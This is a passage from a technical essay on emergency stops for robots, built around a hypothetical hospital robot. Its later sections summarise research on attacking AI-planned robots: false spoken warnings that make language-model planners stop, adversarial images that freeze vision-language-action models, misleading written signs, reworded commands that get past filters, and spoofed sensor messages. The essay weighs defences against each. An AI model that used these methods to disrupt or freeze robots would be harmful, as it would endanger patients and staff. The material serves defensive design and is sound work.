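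Once the bucket had begun to empty, freezing became the better option, leaving at most 0.24 m³ on the closed site, against 0.33 m³ for the checked stop. The best exit therefore depended on the phase, as it does for the hospital robot. The simulator also paused while the software worked out the stop, typically for 0.14 seconds, whereas a real excavator would have kept moving.

If an exit permits further movement, a compromised planner could use it to finish a forbidden task. Somebody must therefore approve the movement beforehand, with a time limit, and the robot must not resume its task without fresh permission. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes an arm that works this way when its remote operator keeps pushing towards a forbidden area. The arm returns to its starting pose at limited speed, discards the operator's last target and stays paused until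 the operator authorises it again. The same exit would be wrong for the hospital robot during a handover, because it would pull the medicine out of the patient's hand.

### The Cruise pullover

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, chose the wrong end state in San Francisco, with severe consequences. A human driver in the next lane had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used reports from an investigation Cruise had commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

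The robotaxi struck the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph, until its computer detected a slipping wheel and stopped the car. If it had not detected the slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software was designed to choose between pulling over and staying put after a collision, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Here it wrongly classified a frontal impact as a side impact and chose to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car had also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane beside the kerb, so there was nothing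 to gain from pulling over.

Pulling over was meant to achieve a minimal risk condition, the road vehicle term for a safe end state. Koopman points out that the term describes a stable stop and doesn't guarantee minimal risk. He argues that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that the car requested remote help but didn't wait for an answer. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving.

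Cruise recalled all 950 of its systems for a software update that would have kept the car where it was. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles.

Koopman suspects that public anger about stranded robotaxis may have encouraged a design so quick to clear the road. He thinks a short wait for remote staff is justified regardless of the pressure to keep traffic moving. People could exploit the wait to hold up a car, since a hard enough blow to the bodywork might register as a collision. If staff connect in five seconds and need half a minute to look around, such a prank blocks a lane for 35 seconds, which is a minor harm compared with driving over someone.

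The hospital robot's table needs the same correction. Its exit while driving is to creep towards the wall for up to 2 m, which makes sense after the robot loses its network link. But after a bump, a patient's foot might be under a wheel, so the robot should stay where it is until someone has checked under it.

### Postponing a passenger's brake

Railways face a similar problem with passenger alarms. A passenger may have good reason to pull the handle, but a train that brakes at once may stop in a tunnel or on a bridge, where nobody can get out and help is slow to arrive. BSI's *railway applications passenger alarm system system requirements for mainline rail* aims to let passengers inform the driver, and to let the driver keep the train moving or stop it at a safe location. The system stops the train automatically if the alarm is pulled at a platform or if the driver does not acknowledge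 it.

A command to brake normally overrides everything else on a train. A guide to the technical rules from OTIF (2026), the intergovernmental organisation for international rail transport, lets the driver deliberately suppress the command, for example to override a passenger alarm, but only in situations that the operating procedures describe. Railway News' *Europe's Smart Rail Alarms* explains that the train then brakes at the next safe point, such as a station, unless the driver has assessed the situation and cancelled the alarm.

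This arrangement makes the alarm much less useful to a prankster, who can no longer count on stranding a train in a tunnel. Passengers lose little protection, because they can still raise the alarm with a single pull, and the train stops if the driver is incapacitated. It also gives the decision to a trained person on the train, who shares the risk.

The arrangement suits emergencies such as a heart attack on board, where stopping the train doesn't help the patient until medical help can reach the train. It would not suit someone whose sleeve is caught in a robot's arm. The hospital robot could have a second button, clearly different from the emergency stop, that calls a nurse and sends the robot to the nearest place where it can wait without blocking the corridor. If nobody answered the call within a set time, the robot would stop there and wait for someone to come.

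## Deciding who may stop the robot and who may restart it

The hospital robot's trigger table lists the people who can stop it. The designer must also decide which of them should be able to, and can choose from three policies.

| Policy | A visitor sees a child's hand caught in the arm | A prankster wants to halt one robot | An outsider transmits a false stop command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may stop the robot, from anywhere | Presses the button | Presses the button | Up to ten robots stop |
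| Only identified people may stop it | Has to find a member of staff | Needs somebody's badge | The robots ignore it |
| Anyone nearby may stop it, but remote stops need proof of identity | Presses the button | Presses the button | The robots ignore it |

The second policy resists misuse best, but it is unacceptable for an emergency stop because the hand stays trapped while the visitor looks for a nurse. IDEC's *ISO13850*, an industrial switch maker's guide, quotes the rule that emergency stops must be directly accessible to the operator "and others who could need to actuate them". The standard also advises against text on the button, and IDEC explains that people may hesitate over words they can't read.

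The third policy is the best for most robots that work among the public. A prankster beside the robot can halt only that robot, risks being seen, and could stop it anyway by standing in its way, so requiring a badge to press the stop button would prevent little misuse. Someone who can send remote commands might repeatedly halt the whole fleet from the car park. Remote users are rarely the people caught in the machine, so they can identify themselves in advance. For example, a supervisor could log in at the start of a shift and then stop a robot with a single press. Spoken commands are harder to fit into this policy because a loudspeaker can carry a voice from somewhere else.

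### Why restarting needs more authority

Many people should be allowed to stop the robot, but only a few to restart it, because a mistaken stop usually wastes time, whereas a mistaken restart can crush somebody. A visitor who pressed the stop button may not know whether a patient's foot is under a wheel, and may have left by the time anyone wants the robot to move.

ISO already requires that resetting an emergency stop not set the machine moving. According to IDEC, the machine's instructions must also tell users that, before releasing the button, they should inspect the machine and find out why someone pressed it. This rule implies that the person who restarts the robot is standing next to it and knows what to look for.

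Manufacturers differ in what they require before a stopped robot can move again. On a laboratory robot from Opentrons, the user twists the button to release it and then confirms on a touchscreen or in an app that the robot may move. Burro's *Safety Systems* describes a farm robot whose stop buttons only pause the current task, which the robot tries to continue once someone clears the stop. That may be convenient in a vineyard, but in a hospital a curious child could set an 80 kg robot moving by twisting the button back.

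Designers used to prevent unauthorised resets with a key in the button. The standard now advises against this, because someone who hits the button in a hurry could injure their hand on a key left in it. IDEC suggests padlocks instead. Each worker who enters the danger zone hangs a personal padlock on the pressed button, and nobody can release the button until the last worker has come out.

A badge reader would suit the hospital robot's restart, although it was wrong for the stop. If the reader is slow or the nurse has forgotten her badge, the robot just stays where it is. But nobody should need a badge to free a patient, so staff must be able to push the arm aside and roll the robot away by hand while it is stopped.

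The software needs the same separation. If one account can both stop and restart robots, a thief who steals its password can start a machine while a technician is working underneath it. With an account that can only stop robots, the thief could cause delays, which are much less dangerous. After an emergency stop, the robot should accept a restart only from someone beside it.

### How much one button should stop

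An emergency stop's span of control is the part of the machinery that it stops. ISO defines it as a "predetermined section", so the designer has to set it in advance. It can be part of a machine, a whole machine or a group of machines.

IDEC lists conditions for using several spans. Each span must have clear limits, and a person at the button must be able to see what the button stops and connect it with the hazard. Pressing the button must not create new hazards, increase the risk in any span, or prevent someone from starting an emergency stop in another.

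A red button on the hospital robot's body easily meets these conditions, because people will expect it to stop the robot it is attached to. A wall button in the pharmacy, where three robots load medicines side by side, could reasonably stop all three if a sign or floor marking shows the area it covers. A public button for the whole fleet would be hard to justify, because it would stop robots that the person pressing it can't see, and one of them might be in a lift doorway.

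When an emergency stop covers only one robot, people may press the wrong button. Agilent's *Stopping the robot motors* warns users that the emergency stop on the BenchBot laboratory robot stops only that robot, and that in an emergency they should use a separate system-wide button that stops every device. If two hospital robots pin a porter between them, pressing the button on one leaves the other free to push. The second robot's scanner or bumper then has to stop it, and the designer needs to test that case.

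### False stop commands on the railways

The best evidence on remote stops that need no proof of identity comes from railways. Polish trains have a system called Radio-stop, in which an alarm signal applies the emergency brakes of every train in range. The receivers could not distinguish a railway worker's signal from one sent by anyone else with a transmitter.

On the evening of 25 August 2023, false signals halted about 20 passenger and freight trains in north-western Poland, and another train stopped the next day. Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* reports that service resumed within hours. The perpetrators mixed the signals with the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. The incident drew attention because of the war in Ukraine, but the head of a Polish association of security officers told the publication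 that the network operator already recorded several hundred cases of misuse a year.

More false signals followed. On one Tuesday, 25 trains had stopped in four provinces by 1 p.m., according to Radio Kraków. The network operator's president, Ireneusz Merchel, said that such signals delayed passenger trains by between less than a minute and about a dozen minutes, and never affected safety. He had an obvious interest in reassuring people, and a hard stop can throw a standing passenger. But he also pointed out that Radio-stop had prevented many dangerous events, which is a good reason not to just switch it off.

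The delays stayed short partly because the right people could restart the trains quickly. In another report by Radio Kraków, Merchel explained that the dispatcher and driver contacted each other immediately to check whether the alarm was genuine. If it wasn't, the trains moved on within minutes.

Catching the culprits took far more effort. ABW, Poland's internal security agency, reports that five services cooperated to arrest one man as he tried to stop another train.

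Replacing the system has been slow. In 2023 Merchel put the cost of new radios at about 200 million złoty, most of which the train companies would pay. Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), the Polish infrastructure ministry, told parliament that the old system could be retired only once a digital one, GSM-R, was running. The current project covers about 13,800 km of line, and the ministry could give no completion date because the network operator was in mediation with its contractor. As a stopgap, the operator was replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could use a harder-to-imitate alarm signal.

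The network operator PKP PLK announced in *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) that GSM-R would cover about 1,500 km, with the newest sections in full operation from 8 March 2026. It expects the change to greatly reduce unauthorised alarms. But adding a more secure radio does little to protect a train that still accepts the old signal.

The American case concerns a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. Many freight trains have a device on the last carriage that receives braking commands from the locomotive by radio. In July 2025 CISA published an advisory on this link's weak authentication. The September revision, *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, warned that an attacker within radio range could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. Brake failure is worse, because it would take away protection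 that the crew relies on.

CISA recommended firewalls, isolated networks and secure remote access. These are sensible for offices and depots, but they can't make a device on the back of a train check who sent a command. Siemens, one of the affected manufacturers, said that it planned no software fix for existing devices and that the long-term answer was new equipment.

The Association of American Railroads announced in May 2025 that replacement would begin in 2026, according to CyberInsider. Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits with reporting the flaw, estimated that it could take five to seven years and cost $7 billion to $10 billion. OODA Loop's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* notes that researchers first reported the problem more than a decade ago, and counts roughly 25,000 locomotive units and 45,000 rear-end devices. Smith's estimate therefore comes to $100,000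 or more per device, so presumably it either includes much more than the hardware or is too high.

A hospital can update ten robots in an afternoon if their maker designed them to allow it. Before signing the contract, a buyer should therefore ask whether the robots can accept a new authentication method and permanently reject the old one.

### The Raven II experiments of 2015

*To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci, Herron and colleagues, 2015) shows what can happen when false commands keep arriving after each reset. The team tested the Raven II, a remotely operated surgical robot used for research at 12 universities, on rubber blocks instead of patients. The results are old and don't describe the security of today's surgical robots.

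The Raven II's software halted the whole system (a protective stop, in this report's terms) whenever a command would have moved the robot's arms too fast or into a forbidden area. The robot accepted valid commands from any source, and researchers found that they could trigger the stop repeatedly by sending false ones. The operator could then never properly reset the robot, which made surgery effectively impossible.

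Bonaci and colleagues wrote that the missing check on the sender was almost certainly an oversight, and recommended that any robot controlled over a public network should at least authenticate every message. When they tested encryption on a separate computer, it added no noticeable processor load and used about 3 MB more memory. They doubted that encrypting all the robot's video would be practical, but that doubt is now outdated because phones routinely encrypt video calls.

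They also suggested monitoring the link for signs of a second sender. Another possible defence is to have the robot discard an impossible remote command instead of responding with a latched stop. The safety controller would still monitor the arm's actual speed and position, and stop the arm if either went out of range.

### Checking who sent a command

A robot authenticates a message by checking that it comes from someone who holds a secret key and that nobody has altered it on the way. An ordinary checksum detects accidental errors, but it can't authenticate a message because anyone can calculate a correct checksum for a false message.

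A common method works with a key K that only the supervisor's console and one robot know. For each command, the console calculates a short code, called a tag:

tag = MAC(K, robot number, command, counter)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose result, called a tag, nobody can feasibly work out without the key, K. The console sends the robot number, command, counter and tag. The robot repeats the calculation with its own copy of K and ignores the message if the tags differ. Somebody who changes "robot 3" to "robot 4" in transit would need a new tag, which they can't produce without K. The same technique can protect whole delivery orders.

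Each robot should have its own key. Otherwise, a thief who takes one robot apart could command all ten. Authentication also doesn't stop a supervisor with a grudge, although a record of accepted commands will show whose account sent them.

The counter protects against replay, in which someone records a genuine command and transmits it again later. It increases by one with every message, and the robot accepts only numbers higher than the last one it accepted. Once the robot has obeyed stop command 418, it will reject a recording of that command. The robot must keep the last accepted number through a power cut, or old recordings would work again after every restart.

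A counter alone does not protect against delayed restart commands. Suppose someone blocks restart command 419 and releases it ten minutes later, when a technician is kneeling beside the robot. The robot has not received a command with that number before, so it would accept this one. To prevent this, the robot can send a new random number whenever someone asks for a restart, and accept only a reply that includes that number and arrives within five seconds.

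This exchange takes time, so it is better not to require it for a stop. Instead, the console can repeat an authenticated stop command, with a new counter value each time, until the robot confirms it.

### When the link goes silent

Authentication can't guarantee that a message arrives, so robots under remote supervision often listen for a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and treat its absence as a lost link. If the robot stops when it loses the link, anyone who jams the radio can stop it without knowing any key, but if it keeps running, a jammer can block an urgently needed stop.

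Suppose the hospital robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s and begins to brake when it has received no signal for 0.5 seconds. If the link fails just as a supervisor presses stop, the robot travels 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 m before braking and another 0.75 m while braking, for a total of 1.5 m. With a two-second timeout, the total would be 3.75 m.

A shorter timeout reduces the distance the robot travels after losing contact, but causes more false stops. Suppose the console sends ten heartbeats a second and the network loses 1% of them at random. With a timeout of 0.2 seconds, two losses in a row stop the robot, which would happen about 3.6 times an hour. With a timeout of 0.5 seconds, it takes five losses in a row, which would happen about once in 32 years of continuous driving. The second figure is far too optimistic for a hospital, where losses come in bursts. A robot that enters a steel lift may lose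 every heartbeat for several seconds, so the designer should measure the gaps along the robot's actual routes.

No timeout solves the jamming problem, so the response to a lost signal should depend on what the remote stop protects. A machine that has no sensors and relies on a distant operator to see people has to stop quickly. The hospital robot still has its scanner, bumper and button when the network fails. After half a second without a signal, it could slow to 0.25 m/s, drive to the nearest waiting place and stop there. Jamming would then leave the robot parked by a wall instead of stranded in a doorway. Under the EU Machinery Regulation, the maker would need to confirm that this short drive counts as part of stopping and not as unsupervised operation.

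Poland's new railway radio, GSM-R, has the same problem. Piotr Combik, a transport security specialist, told Industrial Cyber that losing the connection also triggers emergency braking. He warned that jamming it could affect many more trains than a false Radio-stop signal, because one control point serves a much larger area. Accidental failures can also stop trains. Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026) reports that trains across Germany stood still for about two hours on 23 June 2026 after the digital radio system failed. The operator held them at stations, where passengers could get off. Authentication makes false commands much harder to send, but one fault in a shared digital network can stop trains across a country.

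### A rescuer without a password

Requiring authentication may shut out somebody who is trying to save a life. A firefighter has no account on the hospital's system, and a supervisor's login may expire just when it is needed. If an authenticated remote command were the only way to stop the robot, this risk would be reason enough not to require authentication.

Each robot should have a separate wired stop button that anyone can press without identifying themselves and that stops only that robot. Its wires should run to the safety controller without passing through the main computer or the network, so that the button still works if either has failed. IDEC quotes a similar rule that machines with wireless or detachable controls must keep at least one emergency stop permanently available on the machine itself. The rule also requires measures to keep people from mistaking an inactive wireless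 stop for an active one, such as lighting the button only when it works. Without these measures, a rescuer might lose seconds pressing an inactive handset.

Somebody lying on the floor may be unable to reach the button. The standard recommends mounting hand-operated stops between 0.6 m and 1.7 m above the floor, which suits people who are standing. The hospital robot could also have a bumper that stops the wheels when anyone pushes it, like the one on Burro's farm robot.

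Because anyone can press the stop button, someone could walk through the hospital and stop all ten robots, putting each out of service until staff reset it. But they would have to find every robot and risk being seen each time. This risk of misuse is reasonable to accept so that everyone can stop a robot.

### Publishing ways to disable a robot

A stop button on a robot's body is less useful if the robot is swinging a chainsaw. Satyress Robotics, a Californian start-up, is developing a four-legged rescue robot called Threehalves, which is just under 7 feet (2.1 m) tall and weighs about 240 pounds (109 kg). A human operator is meant to control it from within sight. The robot has an ordinary emergency stop on its stomach, but the company also publishes the locations of points on the robot that anyone could damage to stop it.

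In The Debrief's *It's Obviously Quite Over the Top*, the company explains that air pressure keeps the joints unlocked. If a reservoir loses pressure, pins lock every joint. Pictures on the company's website suggest that people could cause this with a knife or a gun. A company representative argued that nobody can guarantee software will never fail, and that this method locks the brakes from a distance without necessarily wrecking the robot.

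The principle is sound, and brakes that close when the power fails use it too. The stop needs no password or network, and would probably still work if an intruder controlled the computer. Publishing it also makes sense, because a stop is of little use to people who don't know about it, as the death of the maintenance worker Kenji Urada showed.

The choice of method is much harder to defend. A bullet can miss the robot or pass through it and hit the person it was supposed to save. Locked joints could also keep someone trapped in the robot's grip, and the chainsaw might keep running unless something else shuts it off. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To 'Kill It'* (2026) adds that the maker's guidance does not automatically make it legal to shoot one. Nobody has tested any of this, because Threehalves does not yet work and a commercial version is more than two years away.

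A hospital doesn't need a stop that destroys equipment. Its robots are slow enough to approach, and a punctured part would take one out of service for days instead of ten minutes. The maker should still publish instructions for stopping the robot and freeing a trapped person, ideally with a picture on both sides of the robot and a phone number for anyone who can't get close.

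## Handling warnings heard or seen by the robot's AI model

A robot can authenticate a remote stop command by checking the code attached to it, but a spoken warning has no such code. When somebody in the corridor tells a hospital robot that there is danger ahead, its AI planner can judge the warning by little more than its wording.

### How speech and images reach the model

Many experimental robots use a large language model as the planner. At each step, software gives the model a text containing the maker's standing instructions (the system prompt), the current task, a record of recent events, and whatever the microphone has picked up. The model replies with the name of an action, such as driving to a ward or waiting, and conventional software carries it out.

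A vision-language-action model, or VLA, receives camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements directly. An encoder divides each image into small patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers, which the model processes together with the instruction.

*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in voice-driven AI systems, describes three ways for sound to reach a language model. A speech recogniser can transcribe it, an encoder can pass on its numerical features, or software can convert it into discrete units that the model reads much as it reads words.

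A plain transcript leaves out the speaker's tone, loudness and direction. If a porter shouts that a patient has fallen round the corner, and an actor on a ward television says the same sentence, the planner receives two identical lines. The other two methods can preserve the voice and the background noise, which might show that the actor's line came from a television, but a recording of a nurse would still have the nurse's voice. The survey also points out that hearing a sentence correctly does not establish who said it, whether it was meant for the robot, or whether the speaker is allowed to change what the robot does.

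### False warnings and a simulated home robot

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) measures how often false warnings stop a robot. Denial of service means making a system unavailable to its users. This kind is "semantic" because it works through the meaning of words, without overloading or breaking into a computer.

They simulated a home robot making single decisions at points taken from household conversations. The model received a computer-generated photograph of a room, its task, the conversation so far and an audio transcript containing a short false warning in ordinary language. It then chose one of 25 actions, such as fetching things, stopping or alerting a person. The models were Google's Gemini-3-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B and the openly available InternVL3.5-38B. All four are much weaker than the strongest models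 now available, which may react differently.

Steinberg and Gal used two measures:

hard-stop rate = trials in which the robot stopped completely ÷ all trials

disruption rate = trials with a hard stop, a false alert or a wait ÷ all trials

Here, a wait means the robot acknowledged the warning instead of taking the next step in its task. The team calls the two measures attack success rate and disruption success rate.

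They tried seven system prompts. The table gives the results for the five most effective warnings, averaged over the four models.

| What the system prompt told the model | Hard-stop rate | Disruption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treat audio as trustworthy | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on the registered operator's voice | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Compare the warning with the camera image | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Continue cautiously and alert the operator, without a hard stop | 24.2% | 53.0% |
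| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Wait for three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |

The last prompt did well on hard stops, but the robot was still disrupted in about two trials in five. The rule would also be dangerous in a real corridor, because if a visitor needs three seconds to shout three times, the hospital robot travels 4.5 m at full speed before it begins to brake.

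Qwen3-VL had the largest gap between how often it stopped and how often it was disrupted. When prompted to distrust audio, it stopped in 10% of trials but was disrupted in 98%. In 88% of trials, it used a turn to acknowledge the warning, typically with an explanation that it would not act on it, instead of continuing the task.

The 98% exaggerates the effect of the false warnings because it was only 31.5 percentage points above the rate for the same model and prompt with no warning. This implies that the robot stalled in about two thirds of trials even without a warning. Elsewhere the paper gives 59.8% as this model's highest rate without a warning, so the baseline is uncertain. The disruption rate also counts an alert to the operator as a failure, even under the prompt with instructions to send one.

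The prompt to distrust audio had a worse side effect. With it, the models' response rate to genuine hazards fell below 7% in all four cases, and to 0.6% for GPT-5-Nano. A robot that avoids false stops by ignoring nearly all warnings loses the protection that the microphone was meant to add. Steinberg and Gal say that every prompt that reduced false stops also weakened the response to real hazards, although their detailed figures mainly cover the prompt to distrust audio.

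The prompts also had unpredictable effects. Asking InternVL to compare warnings with the camera image raised its hard-stop rate from 45% to 71%. Telling Qwen3-VL to obey only the operator's voice raised its rate from 84% to 94%. This is less surprising, because a model can't recognise a voice from a transcript. A manufacturer who changes the model would therefore have to retest the prompt.

### Why varied warnings worked better than repeated ones

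Repeating a false warning generally didn't make the robot more likely to stop. Averaged over the four models, one false warning stopped the robot in 62% of trials, and the same warning given three times stopped it in 53%. Three different warnings stopped it in 91%.

Steinberg and Gal attribute this to the models treating different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. This would be sensible if the warnings came from separate witnesses or sensors, but here a single source could have produced all of them. The models' written reasoning mentioned two or more kinds of signal in 63% of the stops after varied warnings, compared with 46% after repeated ones. After repeated warnings, it more often described the repetition itself as a sign of urgency.

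Another possible explanation is that a larger vocabulary is more likely to include a phrase to which the model is especially sensitive. To test this, the team compared warnings of the same kind with warnings of different kinds. With three warnings, mixed kinds stopped the robot in 45.3% of trials and similar ones in 37.6%. With two, the gap was smaller, at 31.3% to 28.0%. These results support corroboration but do not prove it, and Steinberg and Gal present it as a hypothesis.

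They also overstate the size of the effect. In their summary, they say that two different warnings are two to four times as effective as a repeated one, but the ratio in their main comparison runs from 1.03 for Gemini to 1.97 for Qwen3-VL. Even with the smaller effect, designers should count several warnings through one microphone as one source, however much the warnings differ.

Repeated false alarms also didn't make models stop less often. In four-turn conversations with the trusting prompt, two of the models stopped three to four times as often as at isolated decision points, apparently because their own earlier remarks about safety made them more likely to stop.

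At least in Qwen3-VL, the tendency to stop seems to come from a more general habit of following instructions rather than from safety training. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of the model whose safety training had been removed by editing its internal weights. Its overall hard-stop rate was 14.5%, against 13.8% for the normal version.

Removing the training did not solve the problem either. The edited model caused disruption in 65% to 95% of trials without any false warning, and its response to genuine hazards fell to zero from an already low 1.6% in the normal version.

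### Images that leave a robot inactive

An image can also freeze a robot without containing any warning a person could read. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) slightly altered camera images so that a VLA would keep choosing to do nothing, whatever instruction it received. This worked for 73.3% of images on SpatialVLA, 95.4% on OpenVLA and 59.8% on π0, an average of 76.2%. Random noise of the same strength never froze SpatialVLA or π0 and froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases, so ordinary camera noise is unlikely to have the same effect.

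The team worked only in simulation, needed full access to the model's internal parameters, and tested no defences. Their result therefore shows a weakness in these three models, but a hospital could not use it to estimate how likely an attack on a moving robot in changing light would be.

A frozen robot may be harder to notice than one that has made a protective stop, because it looks as if it has finished its task or is waiting for one. A timer outside the AI model could help, much like the arrival-time monitor that Colledanchise suggests. If the hospital robot has an open delivery but has made no progress for, say, 20 seconds, and no other part of the system has recorded a reason, the timer would alert a supervisor, without having to identify what was wrong with the image.

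A later paper, *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026), tests a defence against related attacks, in which a printed or digital patch in the camera's view disturbs a VLA's movements. A patch can't change the readings from the robot's joints, so the software uses those readings to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, then compares this with where the model's visual features place it. A large difference suggests an attack.

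A real robot arm that had to put a toy duck into a bowl succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. With the defence on, the software detected the patch in all 20 trials and the arm completed 16. The defence hid suspicious parts of the image from the model and let the robot continue. This is much better than stopping, because a detector that halted the robot whenever it found a patch would give the attacker another way to stop it.

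The method catches attacks that disturb the model's view of the robot itself, but it could miss an image that misleads the model about an object and leaves the arm's appearance unchanged. The team did not test it on the images from *FreezeVLA*.

### Keeping speech out of the planner's trusted input

Steinberg and Gal conclude that a robot should treat audio as untrusted and the language model should not decide alone whether a warning is genuine. They recommend checking the speaker's voice before the transcript reaches the model, using a separate classifier for warnings, and adding hardware safeguards. They tested none of these, so the design below is partly a proposal.

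In the hospital robot, the planner's trusted input would contain the authenticated delivery order and the robot's own state. Speech would go to a separate program that fills in a short form with the kind of hazard, the place, the speaker if known, and the time. Fixed rules would determine the first response from the form, and the planner would receive only the result, such as a speed limit of 0.25 m/s in this corridor for the next 20 seconds.

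The planner would then never read the spoken sentence, so it could not use up its turns acknowledging it. The program that fills in the form may also use a language model, and a false warning could still mislead it. But the program could only choose among the entries on the form, and none of them would let a passer-by cancel a delivery or open the medicine drawer.

Filtering the transcript for suspicious wording is simpler, but a filter that removed every mention of danger would also remove the genuine warnings. Filters that look for hidden commands can miss reworded ones. In *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026), a filter in front of a robot's language model blocked all the known patterns but let through 58 of 570 trials with reworded versions.

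### Labelling the source of each warning

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 58 attacks and 61 defences, proposes that every piece of information in a robot should carry a label. The label would state the information's source, the speaker's or sender's identity and authority, the time, any evidence that nobody has altered the information, and what it may influence.

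A warning from an unknown voice might be labeled so that it can make this robot slow down and request a check, but can't affect the other nine. The warning should also expire. Liu and colleagues warn that a brief attack can become a lasting one if a robot has long-term memory. Without an expiry time, one false warning on Monday might keep the robot out of a corridor all week.

Labels help only if ordinary software enforces them, because a model can read a label and still act on the warning. In one of Steinberg and Gal's setups, the transcript marked the operator as verified and the source of the warning as unknown. Compared with an unlabelled transcript, this reduced InternVL's hard-stop rate from 11.8% to 4.9%, averaged over all the prompts and warnings. But the rate rose from 8.1% to 10.4% for Gemini and from 12.2% to 14.0% for Qwen3-VL.

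A third setup gave the operator a separate text channel, and hard-stop rates fell to between 2.2% and 3.9%. This is weak evidence for keeping speech and instructions apart, because the paper describes the false warning as audio in one place and as part of the operator's text in another.

Written signs raise the same problem, since a robot can read a misleading notice as easily as a true one. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that edit images or control a robot arm. A filter that removed all written instructions from the scene blocked all the misleading ones, but it also blocked the helpful ones.

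Their alternative splits the work into three calls to the model. One lists any instructions visible in the scene, another judges whether they should override the user, and the last makes the plan. The agents followed misleading signs in about 2.5% of cases on average, and most of the models kept more than 95% of the helpful ones. The first two calls were both necessary. When Gemini listed the signs without judging them, it followed misleading ones in 36% of cases, up from 5.5% with no defence.

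This result is less reassuring about false warnings than it sounds. The helpful signs in the tests were mostly cautions, such as a notice about wet paint, while the misleading ones contained instructions for a new task. The judging step therefore learned to tell a caution from a command. A false notice about wet paint would probably pass as helpful, because nothing in its wording shows that the paint is dry.

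### Checking a warning against physical sensors

Only evidence from outside the warning can show whether it is true. In Steinberg and Gal's experiment, the models rarely made a hard stop when a warning described a hazard that a camera could see. They had no readings from inside the robot, such as motor temperature, so they could not check claims about its condition.

The hospital robot already has many of the sensors it needs. The responses in this table are examples that a designer would have to test.

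| Claim in the warning | What can check it | What the robot does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is in the robot's path | Scanner, camera, bumper | Slows to 0.25 m/s |
| Someone is caught in the arm | Force sensors, camera, a person nearby | Holds the arm still and lets it give way to a push |
| The robot has an internal fault | Temperature, motor current and battery readings | Slows to 0.25 m/s and reads them at once |
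| There is danger elsewhere in the building | Fire alarm system, supervisor | Clears any doorway, then waits by the wall |

The check should run in ordinary software with direct access to the readings. InternVL's results with the camera prompt show that asking the language model to make the comparison is not equivalent.

A warning is harder to handle when the sensors contradict it. A scanner aimed along the floor can't detect a hand reaching over the drawer, and a camera can't see round a corner. People's warnings are most valuable where the sensors are blind, so an empty scan is a poor reason to carry on at full speed. The robot could instead stay at 0.25 m/s for 20 seconds, ready to stop within a few centimetres, and ask a supervisor to look through its camera.

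If the warning was false, those 20 seconds at low speed delay the robot by about 17 seconds. A latched stop that needs a visit from a technician would delay it by ten minutes. A prankster could keep repeating the warning, so the robot also needs a limit on how often unconfirmed speech can slow it down.

An attacker might also try to falsify the sensor data. Dorzhiev fed invented obstacle readings into a simulated robot's internal messages, and the language model acted on them in every trial. The messaging software accepted data from any program on the network, as it does by default. The checks in the table therefore depend on authenticating sensor messages and on reading the sensors directly, instead of through a summary that another program could have written.

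### A separate detector for urgent stops

All this checking takes time, and someone whose fingers are about to be crushed can't wait for it. A small program that detects only spoken stop commands can bypass the language model.

*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes such a detector for a wheelchair-mounted arm. The detector runs on the device and halts the arm directly, while other requests go through a language model and then fixed rules that can accept them, reject them or ask for clarification. The detector stopped the arm on all 20 spoken stop commands, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds. The slower language-model path handled 55 of 60 voice commands correctly, including unclear requests and speech not meant for the robot.

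At top speed, the hospital robot would travel about 0.3 m in the 210 milliseconds before it began to brake. Detecting 20 commands out of 20 is encouraging, but a detector that misses about one in seven could still do that. The spoken stop can only supplement the button, and a hospital would need to test it in many more trials, with alarms sounding, people wearing masks and patients who can hardly raise their voices.

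*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a similar stop on an industrial arm. The speech recogniser detects the stop word before the planner receives anything, and the stop worked in all trials with three speakers. But another spoken word releases it, so anyone within earshot, or a television, could restart the arm. On the hospital robot, a spoken stop would need the same badge-controlled restart as the button.

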